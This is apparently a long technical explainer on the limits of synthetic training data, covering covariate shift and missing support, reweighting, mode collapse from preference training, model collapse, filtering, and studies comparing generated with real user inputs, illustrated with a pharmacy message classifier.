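A trivial difference is enough to separate generated data completely from real inputs. If every generated message ends with a full stop and no customer's message does, the two supports have no messages in common. A classifier could then, in principle, answer correctly when a message ends with a full stop and wrongly when it doesn't.

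A small Wasserstein distance (the least average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other) is no protection either, since deleting a full stop moves an input very little. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a simpler example with points on a line. The real inputs, at 0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on, all have label 1. The synthetic inputs, at ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on, all have label 0. Each synthetic point is only ξ from a real one, and ξ can be arbitrarily small. The assumption that both sets follow the same labelling rule still holds, because no point is in both. But a classifier that learns from the synthetic points to answer 0 everywhere is wrong on every real point.

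They also considered learners that see real inputs without labels. They proved that even with a shared labelling rule and closely matched inputs, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, however many examples it has. The proof constructs two cases that the algorithm can't distinguish but that have opposite labels on the missed inputs. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it gets at least half of the inputs wrong in one of them. The pharmacy therefore can't obtain a guarantee by collecting real messages unless someone labels some of them.

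### Ruling out abrupt changes

These failures can happen only if an answer flips between nearby inputs. A Lipschitz condition rules that out because it lets a function change by at most a fixed amount, L, per unit of distance.

Odunlami and colleagues apply the condition to two scores. The student's score, f, is positive when it answers "urgent" and negative otherwise, and it changes by at most L_f per unit. The true score, f*, is the logarithm of the odds that the input really is urgent, and it changes by at most L* per unit. Each synthetic input x that the student classifies correctly then has a safe radius:

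r(x) = the smaller of |f(x)| / L_f and |f*(x)| / L*

Within that radius neither score can reach zero, so both keep their sign and the student stays right. For example, suppose the student's score is 4 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, while the true score is 3 and changes by at most 1. The student's score cannot reach zero in less than 2 units, nor the true score in less than 3, so the safe radius is the smaller distance, 2 units.

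Drawing a ball of the safe radius around every correctly classified point in the synthetic support gives a region U, and:

excess error ≤ share of real inputs outside U

This holds even when the supports are disjoint. The idea resembles coverage metrics that draw balls around data points, but here the radius depends on how quickly the answers change rather than on how crowded the points are.

A second bound gives the Wasserstein distance, W, a role:

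excess error ≤ constant × √(ε + r(n) + L × W)

where L combines limits on how fast the student's score and the true label probabilities can change. The term L × W does not shrink as the synthetic set grows. In the example on the line, W is ξ, but the label flips over a distance of ξ, so L is at least about 1/ξ. The product never becomes small.

The pharmacy could not compute either bound, because both depend on the true labelling rule. That rule may also change sharply between similar inputs, such as "I took 2 tablets" and "I took 20 tablets", which differ by one character. Limiting L_f may leave the student unable to represent the true rule, because its score can then change only slowly. Other theoretical work has the same problem. One earlier bound requires the true labels outside both supports, so researchers can estimate it only on artificial tasks. *General Quantification of Covariate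 and Concept Shifts* (2026) offers a tighter alternative to that bound.

### Why reweighting cannot repair a zero

The standard correction for covariate shift multiplies each training example's loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) by the example's density ratio. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that, with enough data, these weights are the best choice when the model cannot represent the true rule exactly, but equal weights are best when it can.

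The pharmacy could give double requests more weight in training, as in testing, but it has no pasted documents to give weight to.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the reweighted loss equals the real loss if the training data's support includes all real inputs. Otherwise it is always too low, because it leaves out the loss on missed inputs. For example, the pharmacy's reweighted error rate is 4.3%, half its real error rate.

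Fang and colleagues use an example with four squares in a two-by-two grid. The training data comes only from the left-hand squares, with red on top and blue below. Reweighting does very well when the right-hand squares have the same colours as their neighbours, but when those colours are swapped, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. In both versions, all the training examples have the same density ratio, so reweighting changes nothing, and the outcome depends on whether the missing squares continue the pattern. Their proposed remedy needs labelled examples from the missing squares.

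Reweighting is also fragile when the ratio is finite but very large. Suppose a kind of message makes up 10% of real use but 0.01% of the synthetic set. A set of 10,000 examples would contain about one such message, with a weight of 1,000, so a single example would represent a tenth of real use. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that a bounded ratio controls the variance caused by such large weights. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the research assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes missing support as typical of modern problems whose inputs consist of many numbers, such as images.

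### What the domain-adaptation bound adds

An older result needs neither overlapping supports nor a shared labelling rule. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier in a given class:

real error ≤ synthetic error + ½d + λ

with a further term for sampling error. To find d, take the two classifiers in the class whose rate of disagreement differs most between real and synthetic inputs, and double that difference. λ is the lowest total of real and synthetic error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

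The main advance is that d counts only differences the student's class of classifiers could respond to. If the pharmacy's student could not detect a final full stop, the full stops would add nothing to d. A team can also estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to separate real ones from synthetic ones.

Either term can also be large when the other is small. In the example with alternating points on a line and classifiers that switch answer only once, d is tiny but λ is close to 1. The impossibility paper by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows that a guarantee needs both terms to be small, even when the generated and real data share a labelling rule.

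For neural networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. If a network of the student's type can separate real inputs from synthetic ones with a 1% error rate on each, ½d is at least 0.98. The bound then allows a student that makes no errors on synthetic data to be wrong on 98% of real inputs. Estimating λ also requires labelled real data, which a team that depends on generated data may not have.

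### What training produced

Odunlami and colleagues also measured how often ordinary training goes wrong. They began with identical real and synthetic disks, each divided between two classes, and gradually moved the synthetic disk away from the real one.

Moving the disk of training inputs across the boundary between the classes removed one class from the training data, and the error rate rose almost in a single step to the level of guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs still had the Bayes error, while the worst already did no better than guessing. Moving the disk along the boundary kept both classes in the training data, and the median run did much better than guessing even after the disks had separated completely. Missing inputs therefore did the most harm when a whole class was missing, but even with both classes present, results varied so widely between runs that a single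 run was an unreliable guide.

They then took all 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet categories, four of big cats and four of bears, and had a vision-language model describe each one. Three image generators each made a picture from every description, and a fourth, which cost more to run, made 1,000. This produced 32,200 images whose content matched the real photographs as closely as the descriptions allowed.

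To find out whether the worst case exists for real pictures, Odunlami and colleagues trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real photographs with inverted labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. No test on generated pictures alone would have revealed this failure. But they had to train on mislabelled photographs to produce it, and they acknowledge that a normal training run would almost certainly never produce such a model.

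For the typical case, they trained 90 architectures from 14 families on generated pictures alone, then tested them on both generated pictures and photographs. Models with lower error on generated pictures tended to have lower error on photographs. The relationship was strongest for the generator Qwen-Image, where error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs (r² = 0.92).

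That is good evidence that a synthetic test can help choose between models. It is weaker evidence about how well the chosen model will work, because two error rates can be strongly correlated even when one is much higher than the other. PayPal's router did far worse on hand-written requests than on its test set, and a correlation across models would not have shown that gap.

The photograph experiment also tested generated data under favourable conditions. Every generated picture started from a description of a real photograph, so the set was unlikely to miss an entire kind of scene. The 90 architectures ranged from very simple networks to vision transformers, and such a wide range of quality tends to raise r². The correlation might be weaker among a few similar candidates.

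On this evidence, a normally trained student will usually do better than the worst case, but the worst case is still a reason not to treat a score on synthetic data as a guarantee. Odunlami and colleagues attribute this to the built-in tendencies of neural networks, but leave open why these tendencies work so well.

### Does separability prove missing support?

Odunlami and colleagues argue that the supports of real and generated pictures are mostly separate. They trained another classifier to tell the two apart, and it was almost always right for all four generators. In theory, a perfect classifier exists if and only if the two distributions have no overlap.

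Separating real from generated data almost perfectly is a much weaker condition than separating them perfectly. Suppose 99% of photographs and 1% of generated pictures have a certain texture, and the two are otherwise alike. A classifier that checks for the texture is right 99% of the time, yet the ratio of real to generated density never exceeds 99, so the generator can still produce every real photograph.

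The deliberately built classifier is stronger evidence. If the ratio of real to synthetic density never exceeded C, the classifier's error on real pictures could be at most C times its error on synthetic ones. Its error was 99.25% on real pictures and 0.5% on synthetic ones, so the ratio must be at least about 200 for some pictures. Even if the ratio is finite, a value that high makes the guarantee for full support nearly useless here.

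Neither result shows what the generated pictures lack. *BIAS-ID* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors separated ImageNet photographs from generated images by compression and size. Odunlami and colleagues do not say they matched the compression of their two sets, so a difference in compression may have contributed to the separation.

Matching file properties would not remove every clue that an image is generated. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) passes real photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The copies keep the original's content, layout, size and format but differ in fine details such as texture and edges, and detectors learn those differences. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found that detectors trained on copies from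 most of the autoencoders it tested performed about equally well, which suggests that the copies share many traces. A detector can therefore recognise a copy of a leopard photograph even though it shows the same leopard in the same pose against the same background.

Classifiers can tell real datasets apart too. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a neural network identified which of three large image collections a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. All three collections were gathered from the web.

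Separability can therefore understate or overstate how much a mismatch matters. If real and synthetic pharmacy messages differed only in the shares of the five kinds, the best possible separator would be right only 65% of the time on an equal mix, even though 10% of real messages belong to kinds missing from the synthetic set. If the synthetic set had all five kinds in the right proportions but ended every message with a full stop that customers never use, a separator would be right 100% of the time. The full stops would probably do the student little harm, since nothing in the training data would teach it a different rule for messages without them.

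A more informative check is to remove the suspected artefact, for instance by stripping final punctuation or compressing both sets of images the same way, and then retrain the separator. Someone can then read the real inputs that the separator still most confidently identifies as real. In the pharmacy's case, those would include the discharge letters.

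## Why generators leave out real inputs

The pharmacy's synthetic set has no pasted documents and no messages in another language. A gap like this can have four causes: the generator never learned to write such messages, it can write them but almost never does, the prompt didn't call for them, or a filter deleted them.

A team can narrow down why a kind of input is missing by prompting the generator for it by name. If the generator writes a convincing discharge letter, for example, it has learned that kind of input, and the gap has another cause. If the rejected examples include discharge letters, the filter is at least partly responsible.

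### Missing knowledge and missing instructions

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes how training text under-represents some groups and how models then overproduce whatever is most common in that text. Only the under-representation can leave a generator unable to write some kinds of input. A generator has seen little text in some languages, and private messages to pharmacies rarely reach the public web. Asking for a kind of input by name is a weaker test here, because the generator will write something in almost any language, and only a reader of that language can tell whether it is any good.

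Prompts can also cause generators to leave out kinds of input. "Write a message that a customer might send to a pharmacy" suggests something short that the customer composed, although it doesn't rule out a four-page letter. Naming the missing kind usually helps, but not always. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. When nothing in the prompt or the story's opening indicated gender, the nurse was typically a woman. Even when the opening included the words "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse a woman in the rest of the story.

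### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to return a few typical outputs when many are valid. The name comes from the mode of a distribution, which is its most common value. Researchers first used the term for an older type of image generator, and Rios-Sialer notes that they apply it rather loosely to language models.

Generators can often produce the inputs they leave out. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models asked to name a US state mostly answered California or Texas. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet for the states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to list every answer to simple questions, covered about 93% of them within 100 answers.

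Most explanations of mode collapse involve post-training. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a huge collection, then post-train it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, raters compare or score answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones they prefer.

### How preference training can sharpen a distribution

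Let p_ref(y) be the probability of response y before preference training, and let r(y) be its reward, a score based on the ratings. Preference training looks for the distribution p that maximises:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old model, and β sets its strength. This penalty is a backward KL divergence, so it is small when the new model merely omits something rare. Dropping a kind of output that the old model produces 3% of the time, and scaling up the rest proportionally, adds only −log 0.97, or about 0.03, to the divergence.

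To find the maximum, define:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels p_ref and leaves:

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p*(y))

The first term does not depend on p. The sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best distribution is therefore p*, which is each response's old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

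Now suppose that raters slightly favour typical text, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They model it as:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for p* gives:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If many responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. The optimum is then p_ref raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever α is positive. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them makes the common outputs more common and the rare ones rarer.

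In the pharmacy example, suppose the base model writes the five kinds of message in their real proportions, each kind counts as a single response, and all five are equally good. If γ is 3, the share of messages in another language falls from 3% to about 0.02%, which is 0.03³ divided by the sum of the cubes of all five proportions, or 0.000027 / 0.144.

| Kind of message | Real share | Share at power 2.4 | Share at power 3 | Chance that 1,000 samples at power 3 include none |
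|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear single question | 50% | 80% | 87% | almost 0% |
| Misspelt fragment | 25% | 15% | 11% | almost 0% |
| Two requests in one message | 15% | 4.4% | 2.3% | almost 0% |
| Pasted document | 7% | 0.7% | 0.24% | 9% |
| Another language | 3% | 0.09% | 0.02% | 83% |

The generator always has some chance of writing a message in another language, but a set of 1,000 samples would contain no such messages about 83% of the time. Even a set of 10,000 would contain none about 15% of the time.

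A power of 2.4 nearly reproduces the proportions in the pharmacy's synthetic set, which are 80%, 15% and 5% for the three kinds it covers. At that power, though, 10,000 messages should also include about 70 pasted documents and 9 messages in another language. Sharpening could therefore explain the skew but not the absence of these two kinds, which must have another cause, such as the prompt or a rule on length.

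Treating each kind as one response also understates the loss for kinds with many variants, because the power applies to each text separately. Suppose half of a base model's output is one correctly spelt question and the other half is ten misspelt versions of it, at 5% each. At a power of 3, the misspelt versions fall from 50% of the output to 1%. Typos are especially likely to be lost because there are far more ways to misspell a question than to spell it correctly.

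### Evidence for typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to score higher for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

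This is good evidence that α is positive, but the size of γ in practice also depends on β, which varies between models. The test also used the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality. A more typical answer may be easier to read, in which case the raters were right to prefer it.

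There is also evidence that raters' biases pass into the model. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. One experiment used sixty simulated raters who were given biases about the names signed to responses. Another used real raters' ratings and measured their bias towards longer or more heavily formatted answers. Models trained with DPO picked up the bias in every setting and for every model tested. None of the tests covered a bias towards typicality, but it would probably pass into the model too.

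Preference training can also narrow output without typicality bias. If β is 0.1 and raters score neat messages just 0.5 points above untidy ones, the formula multiplies the odds of a neat message by e⁵, or about 148. This matters for generating data because users' messages often lack the qualities of a good assistant answer, such as clear spelling and complete sentences.

### The stage at which diversity falls

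Zhang and colleagues' own figures show most of the diversity loss occurring before preference training, which does not fit well with typicality bias in raters' preferences being the main cause of mode collapse. They measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 25 of the 35 points were lost before preference training began.

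In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
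|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

The Think version's fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity when it trained on more varied sources, then lost much of it in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues therefore link where diversity falls to the training data as well as the method. The versions differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the data's effect, but it suggests that a generator trained on a few other models' writing may already be narrow before anyone prompts it.

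The models mainly lost variety of meaning. On a story-writing task, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A synthetic set from such a generator could pass a check for repeated phrases and still cover very few kinds of input.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, which became less common. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Mistakes may still be useful in generated training inputs, since real users make many of them.

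Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes during generation cannot fix the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the diversity of Tulu 3's base model by rewording the prompt, which suggests that much of the variety survives post-training.

### A story pattern traced to its training data

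Generators can collapse onto content that is rare in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models from different developers five bare prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% include a lighthouse, 26.5% include the name Elias, and 88.3% include at least one of eleven words, among them "keeper" and "clockmaker". "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

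Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, of which only 3,053, about 4%, contain any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised stage to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. A small minority of stories therefore seems to have had a very large effect.

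The tracing is not conclusive. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared. Their list also includes ordinary words such as "mayor" and "baker", so many of the stories they counted may have nothing to do with lighthouses.

Sharpening alone does not easily explain this pattern, because a power above 1 enlarges only what was already common, though the lighthouse story may already have been the most likely response to such a bare prompt. Much of the other post-training fiction is fan fiction or adult material, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from both. It is therefore hard to guess in advance which outputs a generator will produce most often. The pharmacy's generator might keep writing a message that customers hardly ever send.

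### Why a higher temperature does not choose new topics

Developers often respond to repetitive output by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. At temperature T, the software raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. In principle, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the effect of raising the probabilities to the power 3. But the setting acts on every token, while the topic depends on only a few of them.

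Suppose that at some point in a sentence, the one right next word has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 wrong words share the other 1% equally. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of a wrong word to 32%. Applying the same temperature directly to the pharmacy's kinds of message at power 3 would raise the share of messages in another language from 0.02% to only 0.26%. A temperature of 3 would restore the real shares, but it would also raise the chance of a wrong word to 96%.

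Many systems avoid generating nonsense by excluding the least likely tokens at each step. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Such a cut-off can also exclude the first word of an unusual message, which reduces the message's tiny chance of being generated to zero.

Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models' answers to open-ended prompts stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures, and that the markers chat systems place around each turn narrow the output. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperatures were only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. The TinyStories developers also found that high temperatures added little variety.

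### Repetition across batches

A team that needs thousands of examples usually sends the same prompt many times, and each request has no record of the earlier ones. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write exam questions in 200 batches of five. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the problem depends heavily on the subject.

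Banning overused items can lead a model to overuse others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied character names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. When they gave the models a fixed list of overused names to avoid, other names became overused, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. Scoring suggested names against a running count of those already used worked much better. Combined with choosing names after writing the story, this scoring cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

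Dynamic Context Evolution, Lingo and Chhajer's proposed fix, also keeps a record between batches. The generator estimates how likely another language model would be to give each idea, and the software discards any idea rated at 10% or more. It also stores an embedding of each accepted idea and rejects new ideas whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85. Before each batch, the software rewrites the prompt to list the ten latest ideas, five ideas from the most crowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It then adds one of four rotating instructions, such as "fill the emptiest categories" or "reverse an assumption behind recent ideas".

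Near-duplicates necessarily fell to zero in all three subjects, because the software rejects any idea with a similarity above 0.85, which is how Lingo and Chhajer define a near-duplicate. The number of clusters the ideas form is more informative. For packaging, the full method produced 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17. Rewriting the prompt without the other two parts gave 17 clusters in a single run, and rejecting duplicates alone gave 9, so the rewriting seems to account for most of the gain. However, these results depend on the clustering setting, and plain prompting did better with a finer one.

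The rule against obvious ideas could harm training data for a narrow model. It would have discarded 852 of the 1,000 packaging ideas from plain prompting, and 826 of those were not near-duplicates. Discarding them may suit a search for new ideas, but half of the pharmacy's customers send clear single questions, which the rule could exclude as obvious. The experiments did not test for this harm, because they measured diversity and had no real inputs to cover.

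Strict removal of duplicates can also make a classifier less accurate. With a similarity limit of 0.85, the exam questions yielded only 54 training examples, and a classifier trained on them scored 12.7% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. Raising the limit to 0.90 gave 164 examples and a score of 44.9%. But for packaging, the looser limit lowered the score, partly because it spread the examples over more categories.

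### Reversing collapse with real examples

Fine-tuning can reverse mode collapse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent responses to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the rate among people. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much. On three large public-opinion surveys, three of the four small models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, some models were too varied at the start. The ratios there began between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

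Skobelev and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. They prove that the gap between the model's matching rate and the real one is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the real distribution to the model's. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces forward KL, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write. Preference training uses a reverse KL penalty instead, so it does not strongly penalize omissions.

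A ratio of 1 does not show that coverage is good, because the matching rate depends mostly on common outputs. A generator that never wrote messages in another language, but wrote the pharmacy's other kinds of messages in the right proportions, would have a ratio of 1.06. A larger problem is that the method needs real examples. If a team has only 50 seeds, fine-tuning might just teach the generator to imitate them.

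### Model collapse

Mode collapse occurs in the output of a single model. It differs from model collapse, in which models degrade, including by losing rare cases, when they are trained on model output over successive rounds.

A generator can leave out real inputs by chance alone. Even if it is perfectly accurate, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance (0.999 to the 1,000th power) of missing a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of real inputs. If the next generator learns only from those examples and reproduces their proportions, a missing kind cannot return. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes how rare patterns fade in the early rounds while average performance still looks stable.

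Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, note that the term covers everything from a catastrophic rise in test error to subtle distortions of the output. They see the central concern as a loss of diversity and quality, with each additional example helping less.

Much of the dispute is about whether each round replaces the earlier data or adds to it. In a standard simplified model, each round fits a bell curve to n examples and draws the next n from it. If the new examples replace the old ones, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If every round keeps all earlier data, including the original real examples, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of its starting value, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*:

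fraction retained = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, this is about 98%. Ott proves related results and concludes that collapse occurs unless the data are retained or grow quickly enough.

Critics argue that the replacement scenario is unrealistic because few developers would throw away their real data. Jarvis and colleagues accept that this scenario has exaggerated some results, but they still see a threat to communities with little real text, since the amount of generated text can easily exceed it. They also cite a theoretical model in which synthetic data slows improvement even when developers keep the real data. In that model, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. They acknowledge that the model may be too pessimistic.

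A student trained once faces only the first round. It learns from the generator's messages and then produces labels, which nobody uses as new messages, so the 37% risk applies without compounding. Earlier rounds may still have affected the generator. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from other models' writing, and Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of internet content was model-generated by 2025. A team that repeatedly fine-tunes its generator on the generator's own accepted output would also create later rounds.

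### Filters that remove unusual examples

A filter can cause a gap in a single round, even if the generator is perfect. Suppose a generator writes 4,000 messages in the pharmacy's real proportions, and the filter keeps the 1,000 that most resemble the seeds. If every seed is a clear single question, the filter may keep only messages of that kind, since there are 2,000 of them. Coverage then falls from 100% to 50%, although every remaining message is realistic.

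Qiao and colleagues studied what happens when organisations such as hospitals and banks, which often cannot pool their data, compare synthetic examples with an incomplete reference set. They proved that in a bell-curve model, repeatedly keeping only the synthetic examples nearest a fixed target drives the variance to zero, even if each round retains all earlier data. Without this selection, retaining earlier data would protect against the loss of variance.

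They then tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reference set contained only airplanes and the filter kept the images closest to the set's average, airplanes quickly crowded out the other nine classes over successive rounds.

In a less extreme test, they divided the photographs unevenly among ten parties and kept one of every four generated images. After ten rounds, recall (the share of real images within the range of the generated ones) was 0.48 when they chose which images to keep at random. Three established selection methods scored 0.35, 0.40 and 0.47. Building a shared reference from all ten parties' data raised recall to 0.57–0.58.

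The selection methods did reduce collapse when each party had a representative sample. On photographs of faces, they beat random choice even with a skewed reference, raising recall from 0.28 to between 0.46 and 0.51. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a biased sample captures their basic features. Messages to a pharmacy probably have less in common with one another than faces do, so a filter built on a few seeds is more likely to behave as the selection methods did with the airplanes.

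A language model used to filter synthetic messages for quality may mark down misspelt fragments for the same features that make them realistic. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models asked to judge text favour whatever they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Comparing rejection rates across kinds of message would reveal this bias. If the filter discards 5% of clear questions but 60% of fragments, a person should read the rejected fragments before anyone trains a student model on the rest.

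## How much of real input generated sets reach

Several studies have compared generated inputs directly with real ones. In those that most resemble training data generation, the generator had to invent the questions itself. Most of the others gave the generator a real user's goal, so they measured only how it pursued that goal.

### When the generator invents the questions

The data in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* come from Warsaw University of Technology, which was preparing a chatbot to answer students' administrative questions. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and a student survey collected 322 real ones. Two people who knew the faculty well sorted the students' questions into 18 topics, then applied the same topics to the generated set.

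The generated questions covered 17 of the 18 topics, missing only the academic calendar. That topic made up 7.5% of the students' questions, which is the uncovered mass by this count. The proportions were also wrong. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, a density ratio of 3.3, while questions about theses were five times as common in the generated set as among the students' questions. Generating more would not have helped much, since random samples of 165 generated questions covered 93% of the 17 topics on average.

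The generated set also missed a much larger group of questions, the 49% of students' questions that the annotators could not match to any page. These questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. Every generated question had a matching page because the generator had started from the pages. All the calendar questions had one too, so the two gaps do not overlap, and together they make up 56% of what students asked. This generated set therefore contains no examples for training a narrow model to recognise unanswerable questions.

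The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found a similar difference at the Danish National Encyclopedia. Real searches there averaged 7 words, while three sets of generated searches averaged between 10 and 20. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the encyclopedia's articles, and an older model rewrote that set twice, once as natural questions and once as keywords. Even the keyword version had a richer vocabulary than real searches. A typical real search was "human anatomy", while one from the keyword version was "impressionism French painting 19th-century style".

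That difference affected the decision about whether to have a language model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that. Doing so increased the share of searches that returned any source by 14 percentage points for real users and by 33 for the generated keywords. A team that tested only on the keywords would have overestimated the benefit of this slow extra step.

*AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier scored a random simulated message above a random real one 88% of the time (an AUROC of 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5). The model also searched for different things, so shortening its messages would probably not be enough to make them match real ones. The top five passages its searches retrieved had an overlap of only 0.01 with those from real users' searches.

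### Twenty-four simulators with real users' goals

Mehri and colleagues gave user simulators goals from real conversations, so the simulators did not have to choose topics. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public log of people using ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversation with an AI assistant. In the prompt, the researchers told the simulators that users make typos, tend to be lazy and should reveal information gradually.

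The researchers grouped descriptions of each user's behaviour into 500 clusters and compared them under six headings. To check the clusters, they showed 15 participants sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

On coding, the two best simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had a forward KL divergence of 0.26 from real users, about ten times the 0.025 between two groups of real users. The gap was larger for writing, at 0.48 for both models and 0.016 between groups of real users. One simulator did better on writing, at 0.39, but its developers had trained it on WildChat.

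Larger models were not reliably better. Scores improved with size in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion, and the smallest Qwen model beat the next size up on coding. In a small test on writing, a base model came closer to real users than its post-trained version (0.55 against 0.60). This fits the evidence that post-training reduces variety, but the test compared only one pair of models.

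The size of the gap depended heavily on the aspect of behaviour. These are the forward KL divergences for coding:

| Aspect of behaviour | Two groups of real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users request and how fully they specify it | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Background information they give | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| How they respond to answers | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Function of each message in the dialogue | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
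| Communication style | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
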